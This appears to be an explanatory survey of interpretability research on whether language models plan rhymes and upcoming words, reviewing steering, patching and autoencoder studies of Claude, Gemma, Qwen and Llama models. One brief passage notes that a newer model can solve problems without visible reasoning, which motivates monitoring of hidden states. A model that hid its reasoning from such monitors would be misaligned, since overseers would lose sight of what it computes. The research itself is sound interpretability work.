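Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample", drawn from the quarter or so of prompts on which the graphs were informative. This selection makes it hard to generalise from the rabbit couplet, but it weakens the claim that the model planned that couplet much less. The researchers also chose their feature labels and groups before measuring the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

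If a large contribution to "rabbit" passes through an error node, the graph shows that something is missing but not what it is. The model could therefore plan the rhyme and also improvise it at the end of the line by a route that the transcoder doesn't capture. Claude did combine two routes on the Dallas prompt, where it reached "Austin" partly through Texas and partly by a shortcut.

Because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, it cannot explain why the end of the second line attends to the line break or how the model detects that a rhyme is due. In the antonym experiment, one crucial interaction worked by changing where attention heads attended, and the researchers say their method cannot detect such effects. A similar interaction in a couplet could determine whether the model uses its planned word at all.

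Some interventions are also weaker checks than they seem. The researchers hold the altered activity in place up to a chosen layer, so effects on features below that layer are guaranteed to agree with the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. The main planning results are of this kind, since they concern the words Claude writes.

Outsiders cannot repeat any of this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. Anthropic published interactive versions of the graphs, but they contain only what its own transcoder extracted. Researchers elsewhere have had to look for the same effect in open models, with mixed results.

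### Explanations of hidden states in plain language

Anthropic studied the carrot couplet again in May 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which translates a hidden state directly into English. It doesn't need a list of features, so it could in principle find a plan that a transcoder misses.

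A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the copy's earlier layers, reads that text and tries to reproduce the hidden state. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

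where $h$ is the hidden state, $z$ is the verbalizer's text and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a closer reconstruction.

Without preparation, a verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a hidden state as input. The researchers began by training both networks on texts from Claude Opus 4.5, which had to guess what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a fragment of writing. After this stage, the reconstructions typically accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the variation among hidden states, rising to 60 to 80 percent by the end of training.

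At the line break after "grab it", the explanation for Opus 4.6 mentioned rabbits repeatedly and also included "habit". To test whether this had anything to do with the rhyme, the researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction $\Delta$. They then added it to the real hidden state at the line break:

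$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the hidden state. At that strength and above, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers put the success rate at roughly half. Some of the lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

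This shows that a change at the line break can alter the ending in Opus 4.6 too, but it is weaker evidence of planning than the Haiku experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may have promoted that word in general. The published example also doesn't show backward planning, because its opening, "His hunger was like a", didn't change and suits almost any animal.

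The researchers also tried replacing the hidden state at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited text. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan, this consistently produced "mouse". This result supports the original finding about the line break without relying on the transcoder's features. On Opus 4.6, the same kind of replacement had no effect. The researchers suggest that their success with Opus may have been limited because its plan matters most at another layer, because the plan is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

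### How far to trust the explanations

The explanation at the line break contains clear mistakes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that the explanation attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the prompt, which contains nothing like it. The explanation also gives "rabbit" as the last word before the line break, where the text has "grab it". So even if the hidden state does represent "rabbit", the explanation doesn't reliably show whether the model plans to write a word or has already read it.

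Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured such errors by checking explanations against the text the model had read. Claims were more often true when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Anthropic therefore reads the explanations for their themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

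A claim about a plan is harder to check, because the plan isn't in the text. The verbalizer began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so if the hidden state contained only the carrot and the rhyme sound of "grab it", the verbalizer might work out "rabbit" on its own. Pal and colleagues' transplants raised the same problem. The verbalizer's initial training may make the problem worse, because Opus 4.5's texts included guesses about what should come next.

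Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee true explanations either. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study of Qwen2.5-7B, altered the guesses used in the initial training. The autoencoders were somewhat robust to irrelevant statements. But one initially trained on entirely implausible statements reconstructed hidden states nearly as accurately as the others, even though 99.3 percent of the statements it produced were implausible. The reconstructor can apparently recover the hidden state from false statements almost as well as from true ones.

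The explanations are more persuasive when another method supports them. In one test, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model still reported 491. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph also showed features for "ends with 91" on the original problem, and stronger attention to the model's own earlier answer than to the tool's. This looks like a simple case of forward planning, though suppressing the early answer would test it more directly.

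Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied five conversations in which Opus 4.6 unexpectedly switched languages. The new language appeared in the explanations well before the model wrote in it. For instance, an early version that answered an English message in Russian seemed to represent the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. This finding supports the explanations, but the model could represent the user's first language without planning to reply in it.

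Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects hidden states directly. Given the errors found so far, the claim that a model "plans to end with rabbit" is best treated as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

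Outsiders can try the method in Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public demonstration that provides explanations for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One of its ready-made examples is about planning in poetry, but the demonstration doesn't give access to Claude's hidden states.

### "Coming fight" and "morning light"

Anthropic's researchers reported another planned rhyme in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Most of the paper presents a theory about which internal representations a model can put into words, but one experiment tests backward planning in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the first line "The soldier marched into the night", the model completes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight".

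The researchers used a technique called the Jacobian lens, which estimates what a hidden state tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change to a hidden state affects the final layer at the same position and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

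Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and then applying the unembedding scores every token in the vocabulary. At the start of the second line, "fight" appeared in this readout as the planned rhyme.

The lens also assigns each token a direction in the hidden state. The researchers measured how much of the "fight" and "light" directions was present and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The model then completed "Prepared to face the" with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

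This is a cleaner test of backward planning than the mouse experiment because "light" rhymes with "night", so the swap gives the model another reasonable ending that keeps the rhyme. The earlier word also changes to "morning", which leads naturally to "light". This meets the stricter definitions of backward planning, which require earlier words to change in a way that helps set up the ending.

The experiment gives less information about when the model chose its rhyme. The researchers made the swap at every token position, including "the", the token right before the word that changed. The model could therefore have used the representation at "the" to choose "morning", without relying on anything it had stored at the line break. It would still have chosen a word to suit a later one, but it would have looked only one word ahead. Making the swap only at the line break would distinguish these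 possibilities, as steering at individual tokens did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The result also comes from a single couplet, presented as an illustration.

The lens assigns directions only to single tokens, so it may miss a planned rhyme that spans several tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar hidden states, fits a separate matrix to each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readouts. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The noise is mainly a reason to distrust the original lens when it fails to find a planned word. It matters less for the "light" swap, because "morning" appeared in the model's output.

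## Tests of the rhyme finding in open models

Since Anthropic reported its finding about Claude, several groups have tested open models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters by changing one hidden state and having the model write its couplet again. Their measurements agree more than their conclusions, which range from universal planning to none. In almost every model, changing the hidden state at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, but changing it at the line break has much effect in only a few. The main dispute is whether the effect at the last word is evidence of a plan.

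### Steering one token in 23 models

Maar and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Llama 3 families with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For nearly every model, they tested both the base version, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. They chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines from each family to calculate steering directions and kept the other 20 for testing. Each model wrote a second line for each test line 50 times, producing 1,000 couplets per family.

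The researchers steered at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and used whichever token and layer worked best. Nearly all the models then produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were the worst at rhyming without steering. Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

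Jacopin repeated the procedure on three of the models and found less uniform effects. Steering cut the rhyming rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 60 to 30 percent, but at a slightly lower strength it raised the rate of Gemma 2 2B by 20 percentage points. The steering directions also range in length from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying them all by 1.5 may disturb some models much more than others. The repeat was small, and the drop in Llama 3.2 3B came from only six lines. These results are a reason to distrust comparisons of how strongly different models respond to steering, but they don't overturn the finding that steering affects rhyming.

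### A plan or a changed memory of the first line

Maar and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of forward planning. They reason that changing an earlier hidden state could not predictably alter a later word if that state contained no plan for the word. This argument fails for the last word of the first line, because the model needs the sound of that word to rhyme at all.

Suppose the first line describes a house built with "sturdy, reddish brick". An improvising model could write most of the second line without using the sound of "brick". At the rhyme, an attention head would copy the sound from the hidden state at "brick", and the model would choose "trick". If researchers had steered that hidden state towards "-ain", the head would copy "-ain" instead, and the model might write "rain". The rhyme would change as predicted even though the model had no plan. Replacing "brick"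 with "pain" in the prompt would have the same effect.

A model could also use the remembered sound earlier in the line without choosing the rhyming word. If it had learned that phrases such as "bathed in" are common in lines that end in "-ight", the sound could make those phrases more likely from the start. The model would not need to represent "light" or "night" until the end of the line. The table shows what each mechanism predicts.

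| Experiment | Model improvises | Sound guides the whole line | Model chooses a word early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the remembered sound changes the rhyme | yes | yes | yes |
| The earlier words also change to suit the new rhyme | no | yes | yes |
| An early change switches between two words with the same sound | no | no | yes |

Some definitions of planning would count guidance by a sound, while others require a particular word.

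### Regenerating the last word

The words before the rhyme can rule out pure improvisation. To test this, Maar and colleagues remove the last word of a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", along with the whole first line. The model then completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with no rhyme to match. If the earlier words lead up to an "-ick" rhyme, the model should produce an "-ick" word more often than chance. The researchers estimate chance from how often the endings fall into the other rhyme families.

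All the models scored above chance. Lines written under steering also led to the target rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to their own. This is hard to explain if the rhyme sound affects only the last word.

However, ordinary lines could pass the test because of their subject. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and the second line usually continues the subject. A line about the moon may well end in "night" even when nothing has to rhyme. Steered lines are a stronger test, since the first line keeps its original subject. But the steering direction is the difference between averages over two sets of lines, so it may include some of their subject matter as well as their sound. Where one word dominated a rhyme family, the researchers replaced its lines with five for each of 17 words, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

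The regeneration test also doesn't measure how early the preparation begins. "Bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light", and a model could settle on that phrase only a few words before the end. To study the timing, the researchers compared the model's predictions with and without steering at every token of the line. In one example from Gemma-3-27B, steering from "-ee" to "-ight" changed the most likely word after "Now", the first word of the line, from "it" to "all". The rhyme sound can therefore influence the wording as early as the second word, although neither "it" nor "all" clearly prepares for a rhyme.

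### How Qwen-3 retrieves a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen studied how the rhyme sound carries over from the first line of a couplet to the second in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second. The largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, or 80 percent counting words that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". They then traced an attribution graph back from the rhyming word for up to 100 successful couplets per model.

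In the larger models, features for the rhyme sound become active only partway through the second line. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of planning at the start of the line. About halfway through, features became active that usually appear two to four tokens before the end of a line. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, and features for the sound "-ayed" became active in the second line. These stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

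The researchers confirmed the role of these near-end features by changing them. Multiplying them by five early in the line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Some lines rhymed several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Multiplying the features by minus five cut the larger models' rhyming rate below 20 percent on couplets they had previously rhymed every time. Redirecting the attention of five heads away from the end of the first line also prevented many rhymes.

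Llama 3.2 1B may retrieve sounds in a similar way. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo, 2025) identifies a "phoneme mover head" in this model, an attention head that promotes information about sounds during rhyming tasks. This doesn't show whether the model plans its rhymes, since a model that improvised them would need such a head just as much.

Hanna and Ameisen next replaced the sound features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original features by minus three and added those from a couplet with a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The success rate increased with model size and reached about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent for ordinary rhyming. They count this as forward planning. But like steering at "brick", the intervention changes the model's record of the sound, so an improvising model would respond in the same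 way.

The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the new lines diverged from the originals earlier than random sampling alone would explain. To test whether the new wording suited the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both versions of the line and had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often with either wording, so the new wording had not made the rhyme easier to produce.

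Hanna and Ameisen also had the models complete the new wording without steering. The models produced the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent after the original wording. The experiment included only couplets that the models had already rhymed successfully, which inflates the score for the original wording, so the gap does not by itself show that the original words were better preparation for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that strong backward planning is absent, though the results for the two largest models lean slightly towards it.

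Maar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about models from the same family, possibly because their test is more sensitive. It leaves out the first line, so nothing prompts the model to rhyme, and even wording that slightly favours the rhyme can raise the score above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, which pushed the model strongly towards the new rhyme regardless of the preceding words. Both results could be correct if the wording favours the rhyme slightly but has little effect on a model that is already being pushed to rhyme.

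### Planning short phrases

A few of the graphs contained something closer to a plan for a word. In couplets that ended with "in the night", a feature that promotes "night" was sometimes active before the model had written the whole phrase. Hanna and Ameisen tested such features in prose, where there is no rhyme to remember. They multiplied the features by three, five or seven while the model continued short fragments of children's stories. In one original continuation, a girl saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "night" feature strengthened, she "saw a cat in the night". Strengthening a "dream" feature led to phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream".

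Hanna and Ameisen then counted how often the model produced the promoted word, kept the text coherent and adapted the preceding words to suit the promoted one. Claude judged coherence and agreed with human judgements on 80 percent of a sample of 100 texts. The researchers judged adaptation by hand because Claude's judgements of it were unreliable. Even the 14-billion-parameter model did all three in only about 10 percent of cases, and smaller models did worse.

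A change in the model's memory of a sound cannot explain these results, because the features promote a particular word and the stories don't rhyme. But the features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the researchers had to strengthen them well beyond their usual level. The researchers suggest that the model may be promoting familiar phrases that end in the word. That would involve planning only two or three words ahead, much less than choosing the rhyme at the start of the line.

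### The carrot couplet in Gemma 2 2B

Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the first line about the carrot that Anthropic had used with Claude. The instruction-tuned version of the model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". For each prediction in this line, they looked for a small set of features that could recover at least 60 percent of the model's prediction when all other features were set to zero. They then searched these sets for features that both promoted a later word and influenced the text leading up to it, and found none.

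The set for "habit" still had about 26,000 features. Some responded to fragments of sound, such as "/et/", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last position, and suppressing them didn't change the earlier words. The researchers' working hypothesis is that the model combines sound and theme to select the word when it reaches the end of the line, which would be improvisation rather than planning.

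This is evidence against an early choice of "habit", but it comes from one couplet. The researchers searched only for features of the MLPs' outputs, so they could have missed a plan carried by attention. Their autoencoders were trained on the base model, which may represent some things differently from the instruction-tuned version.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, initially thought that Gemma 2 2B did reproduce the Claude result. Jacopin used a poem whose third line ended in "about" and steered the model towards "around" at each token in turn. Steering at one token raised the probability of "around" from about 1 in 20 million to 46 percent, but that token was the last in the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin acknowledged that steering at the line break has no such effect in Gemma 2 2B or in Llama 3.2 1B, the other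 model in the study.

If a prompt ends just before the rhyme, the model has no line left to plan. In a later experiment, Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the line break and had Gemma 2 2B write the whole last line. Steering towards "around" at the line break made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines. One of them was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in a rhyme for "about". Jacopin had selected the features because they directly promote a word, and selecting them this way could easily miss features for a plan that takes effect six words later.

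Activation patching avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require identifying a feature. Jacopin paired poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word of the third line, then replaced Gemma 2 2B's hidden state at the line break in every layer with its state from the other poem. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, which is not a significant difference. The model normally matched the original poem's rhyme in only 357 of these lines (28 percent), but if the state at the line break controlled the rhyme, patching should still have switched far more than 11.

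The hidden states at the line break did differ between the paired poems and contained some information about the preceding word, but the rhyme didn't depend on it. Jacopin describes a plan at the line break as "not recovered" in this model rather than refuted. The patch left the third line's last word in place, so it could not test whether the model represents its next rhyme there.

### The line break in Gemma-3-27B

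A larger model from the next Gemma generation does use the line break. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first used probes to predict the rhyme word at the end of the second line. To check that the line break was special, they compared probes there with probes at the first token after it. The largest difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in Gemma-3-27B. In the other two families, only the largest models showed a clear difference.

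Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line of a couplet was "She felt a sudden sense of fright" or the same line ending in "fear". After a successful patch from the "fear" run, the "fright" couplet ended with "someone would appear". The words in each pair are close in meaning, so a changed rhyme is more likely to reflect the sound than the subject. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the hidden states in all layers at one position.

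| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that control over the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break, a shift Ma and Rui call a handoff. Patching the last word was highly effective in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and its effect peaked at layer 33, where 63 percent of lines took the new rhyme.

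They traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of these attend from the line break almost exclusively to the last word. Replacing the outputs of those three had almost no effect, but replacing all five changed the rhyme in 46 percent of lines. In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the last word's hidden state, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted these into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57 percent of lines, which is 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Random sets of heads had no effect.

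All of these patching results come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 sampled lines for each. The 95 percent confidence interval for the peak of 63 percent runs from 48 to 78 percent, and individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent. The interval is far from zero, but five pairs are too few to show whether the same heads handle most rhymes.

The contrast between the models is better supported. Ma and Rui reproduced it by steering the largest model in each family with directions for ten rhyme families. Steering at the line break succeeded in 85 to 95 percent of cases across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the other two models. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering there works in Gemma-3-27B.

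The patching experiments don't test backward planning. Every prompt supplied the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model could not adapt the line's opening to the new rhyme. Ma and Rui also didn't measure whether the remaining words led up to the rhyme. Some of their successful examples look forced. When a patch gave the rhyme sound of "joy" to a line about laughing children, the model continued "until they all became a toy".

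The line break is an important source of the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but the model can also rhyme without information from it. Maar and colleagues prevented later positions from attending to the line break, the last word before it, or both. The model did badly only when they blocked both, though it scored highest on the regeneration test when neither was blocked.

### A sound stored at the line break

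A line break has no rhyme sound of its own, so if changing its hidden state changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information there. That information could be just the sound of the first line's last word, which the five heads in Gemma-3-27B attend to and may simply copy. Ma and Rui also patched MLP outputs at the line break, and this never changed the rhyme. That result fits copying better than a computation at the line break that picks a rhyming word. The model could still have worked out candidate words at the first line's last word and then copied those to the line break.

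In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that seems to represent a sound. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not on the line break after the second line, when the couplet is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyming words but not especially to the line break, which fits the finding that line-break steering fails in that model.

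The Gemma feature also controls the rhyme. The researchers took a couplet that began "In silence, the strongest hearts sometimes softly weep". At the line break, they steered the model away from a feature for "-eep" and towards the "-ight" feature. Of 1,000 second lines, 832 ended in the new rhyme, including "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night". A model that represented only the sound "-ight" could have produced this line, even though the ending suits it well.

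### Why the conclusions differ

The table compares the five main sets of experiments.

| Study | Models | Where they intervened | Method | Test of backward planning | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | last word of the first line, or line break | steering | regenerate the last word without the first line | all the models plan |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | positions before the predicted word | suppressing features | check whether the words in between change | the model improvises |
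| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | end of the first line | replacing sound features | compare old and new wording under steering | larger models plan forward, with little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | last word of the first line, or line break | probes and patching | none | only Gemma-3-27B has a planning site at the line break |
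| Jacopin | four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | line break | steering with features; patching in Gemma 2 2B | none | no plan found at the line break |

Differences between the models explain part of the disagreement. The line break strongly influences the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B, but not in Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Size alone cannot explain this, because Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than the last two. Ma and Rui leave open whether something in the architecture or the training sets Gemma-3-27B apart.

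Most of the remaining disagreement is about interpretation. For the Qwen-3 and Llama 3 models, Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui report the same basic pattern, in which the last word controls the rhyme and the line break does not. Maar and colleagues conclude that the plan is located at the last word, while Ma and Rui conclude that these models keep using the word they have to rhyme with. Ma and Rui's interpretation assumes less, because the last word would control the rhyme even in a model that never planned.

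The claim that planning is universal therefore depends on the regeneration test, which supports the weaker conclusion that in all 23 models the words of the second line tend to suit its rhyme. Even if the sound of "grab it" had slightly influenced the rest of the line, Nainani and colleagues might still have found no plan for "habit".

### Steering between "light" and "night"

To tell whether a model has chosen a particular word or only remembered a sound, researchers can try to switch it between two rhyming words. Claude's change from "rabbit" to "habit" was a switch of this kind. Maar and colleagues tried it with "light" and "night" in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B.

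The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 20 couplets ending in each word, with first lines that strongly suggested it. The Gemma models then wrote 500 second lines for every first line. The researchers kept only the first lines that led to the intended word at least 80 percent of the time, which left a handful for each word. They used these to calculate a steering direction at the line break, then added it after the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Steering changed the probability of a given ending by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B.

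Both effects were weaker than those of steering between rhyme families. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models get larger and might work better in a model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two models and one test prompt are not enough to establish a trend.

A memory of the sound cannot explain the switch, since "light" and "night" share the same rhyme sound. The hidden state at the line break must carry something else that affects the choice of word, which could be a representation of the word itself or of a theme. First lines that strongly suggest "night" are probably about darkness, while those that suggest "light" may mention lamps or the sun. Steering could add one of these themes, and the model could then improvise a rhyme that fits it, much as Gemma 2 2B seems to have reached "habit" by combining the rhyme sound with the theme of compulsion. Researchers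 could test this by calculating the steering direction from first lines that share a theme but lead to different words.

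## Planning for answers, grammar and code

In a couplet, it is hard to tell whether a model has planned the rhyming word or only remembers the sound it has to match, because that sound is already in the first line. The grammatical choice between "a" and "an" avoids this problem. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose the article before it writes "accountant", and nothing in the prompt sounds like that word. Open models show their clearest backward planning in this task, though the plan reaches only one word ahead. Evidence for longer plans, in program code and arithmetic, is harder to interpret.

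### Articles and verbs in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, each after one completed example, and recorded which article each model gave the highest probability. Only 105 of the nouns needed "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 percent of the time. Accuracy on the "an" nouns is therefore more informative than overall accuracy. They also built similar tasks for English verbs and Spanish articles.

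| Choice | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Success on the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | "an": none at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, partial at 4 and 8 billion, over 80% at 14 billion |
| "is" or "are" | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | "is": poor below 8 billion parameters, perfect from 8 billion |
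| "el" or "la" | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) | el pulpo (the octopus) | "la": rises with size, never above 60% |

The small models had trouble with "is" even though they could do the arithmetic. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number and produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number on reaching it, but they didn't use it to choose the verb one token earlier. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, however, tended to write "1" after a wrong "is", so that the number agreed with the verb.

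The researchers traced attribution graphs back from the article to see how a successful model chooses it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at "is", two tokens before the noun, and they activated other features that promote "an". The researchers then intervened on all such features, identifying them automatically by the words each one promotes or responds to. In cases the model had got right, setting these features to zero made the correct article less likely only when it was "an". In cases the model had got wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Multiplying random features did not help.

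These lopsided effects make sense if "a" is the default. A model that lost its representation of "banker" would still write "a", which is correct. It needs to represent the upcoming noun only when the right article is "an", so a correct "a" is hardly evidence of planning.

Amplification also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these models can use features for the noun to choose the article. Their mistakes seem to arise earlier, when those features should become active. When they got "an" wrong, far fewer of the features were active at "is" than when they got it right. The two smallest models seldom had any active, while the largest had many whether or not it got "an" right.

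In Spanish, the researchers found few features for the coming noun, and changing them had little effect. The features they did find respond to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. The researchers suspect that Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish. Results were better in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun. In ten test sentences, the researchers replaced the features for one noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in between about 20 and 52 percent of cases, and the rate generally rose with model size.

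### Two simpler explanations

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together, without a separate step that works out the article from the noun. They amplified the noun features while holding all other features at their original values, so that the change could affect the output only directly. This lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. They also amplified the noun features while the models continued children's stories. If the features promoted the article by themselves, the models should have written "a" or "an" before the promoted noun, but they often wrote the noun and rarely put an article before it.

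Another possibility is that the model stores "an accountant" as a single unit spanning two tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the models also plan. That is reasonable but not decisive, because "there is 1" could be a stock phrase too. Another of their tests is stronger evidence against the single-unit explanation. When they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30 to 40 percent of the time. A model that had stored only the whole phrase "an accountant" should rarely produce "a accountant".

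In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested how models choose between "a" and "an" before words that no model could have stored. They studied three models with one to three billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A model first encodes each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Kim and Lee found a direction in these embeddings that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. They fitted it to regular words such as "apple" and "banana", and it also correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

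Kim and Lee then created 500 artificial words for each model by drawing random embeddings that resembled those of real words. Each model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a", followed by the artificial word. When they increased only the vowel-sound component of that word, the model switched from "a" to "an". The models could not have memorized phrases containing these words, so they must apply something like a general rule. However, the word was already in the prompt, so the test doesn't show that a model can choose a noun itself and then fit the article to it.

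### Forecasting the next word

Kim and Lee adapted the method of *Future Lens* to Wikipedia text. They took the hidden state at the token before a grammatical article and trained a linear map to predict the final hidden state at the article, from which the model predicts the following word. In the late layers, the right word was among the map's five most likely words up to about 90 percent of the time.

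As a control, they trained the same kind of map on passages where a randomly chosen word replaced the article. These maps did much worse, scoring 45.1 percent in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 81.8 percent for articles. French and Italian models showed similar gaps on articles that depend on the following word's sound, with 94.8 percent for articles and 57.0 percent for random words in French, and 91.4 and 36.9 percent in Italian.

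This comparison suggests that models represent the word after next more clearly when the next word depends on it. But the random-word condition was also harder because the next token could be any word, whereas the map for English articles only had to work when the next token was "a" or "an". "The" would be a better control, because it also introduces nouns but its spelling doesn't depend on their sound. The 90 percent figure also doesn't describe text in general, because Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model correctly predicted both the article and the word after it.

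They then tested whether the forecast influences the article. Their linear map can be run in reverse, so they used it to carry the vowel-sound direction back to the position where the model chooses the article. If $s$ is the resulting direction, with length 1, the intervention is

$$h \rightarrow h - (h \cdot s)\,s + \mu\,s$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $\mu$ is the average amount of $s$ in passages with the other article. This replaces the amount of one direction and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. At the best layer, it switched the model's preferred article in 84 to 90 percent of cases. The 70-billion-parameter model switched in 86 percent.

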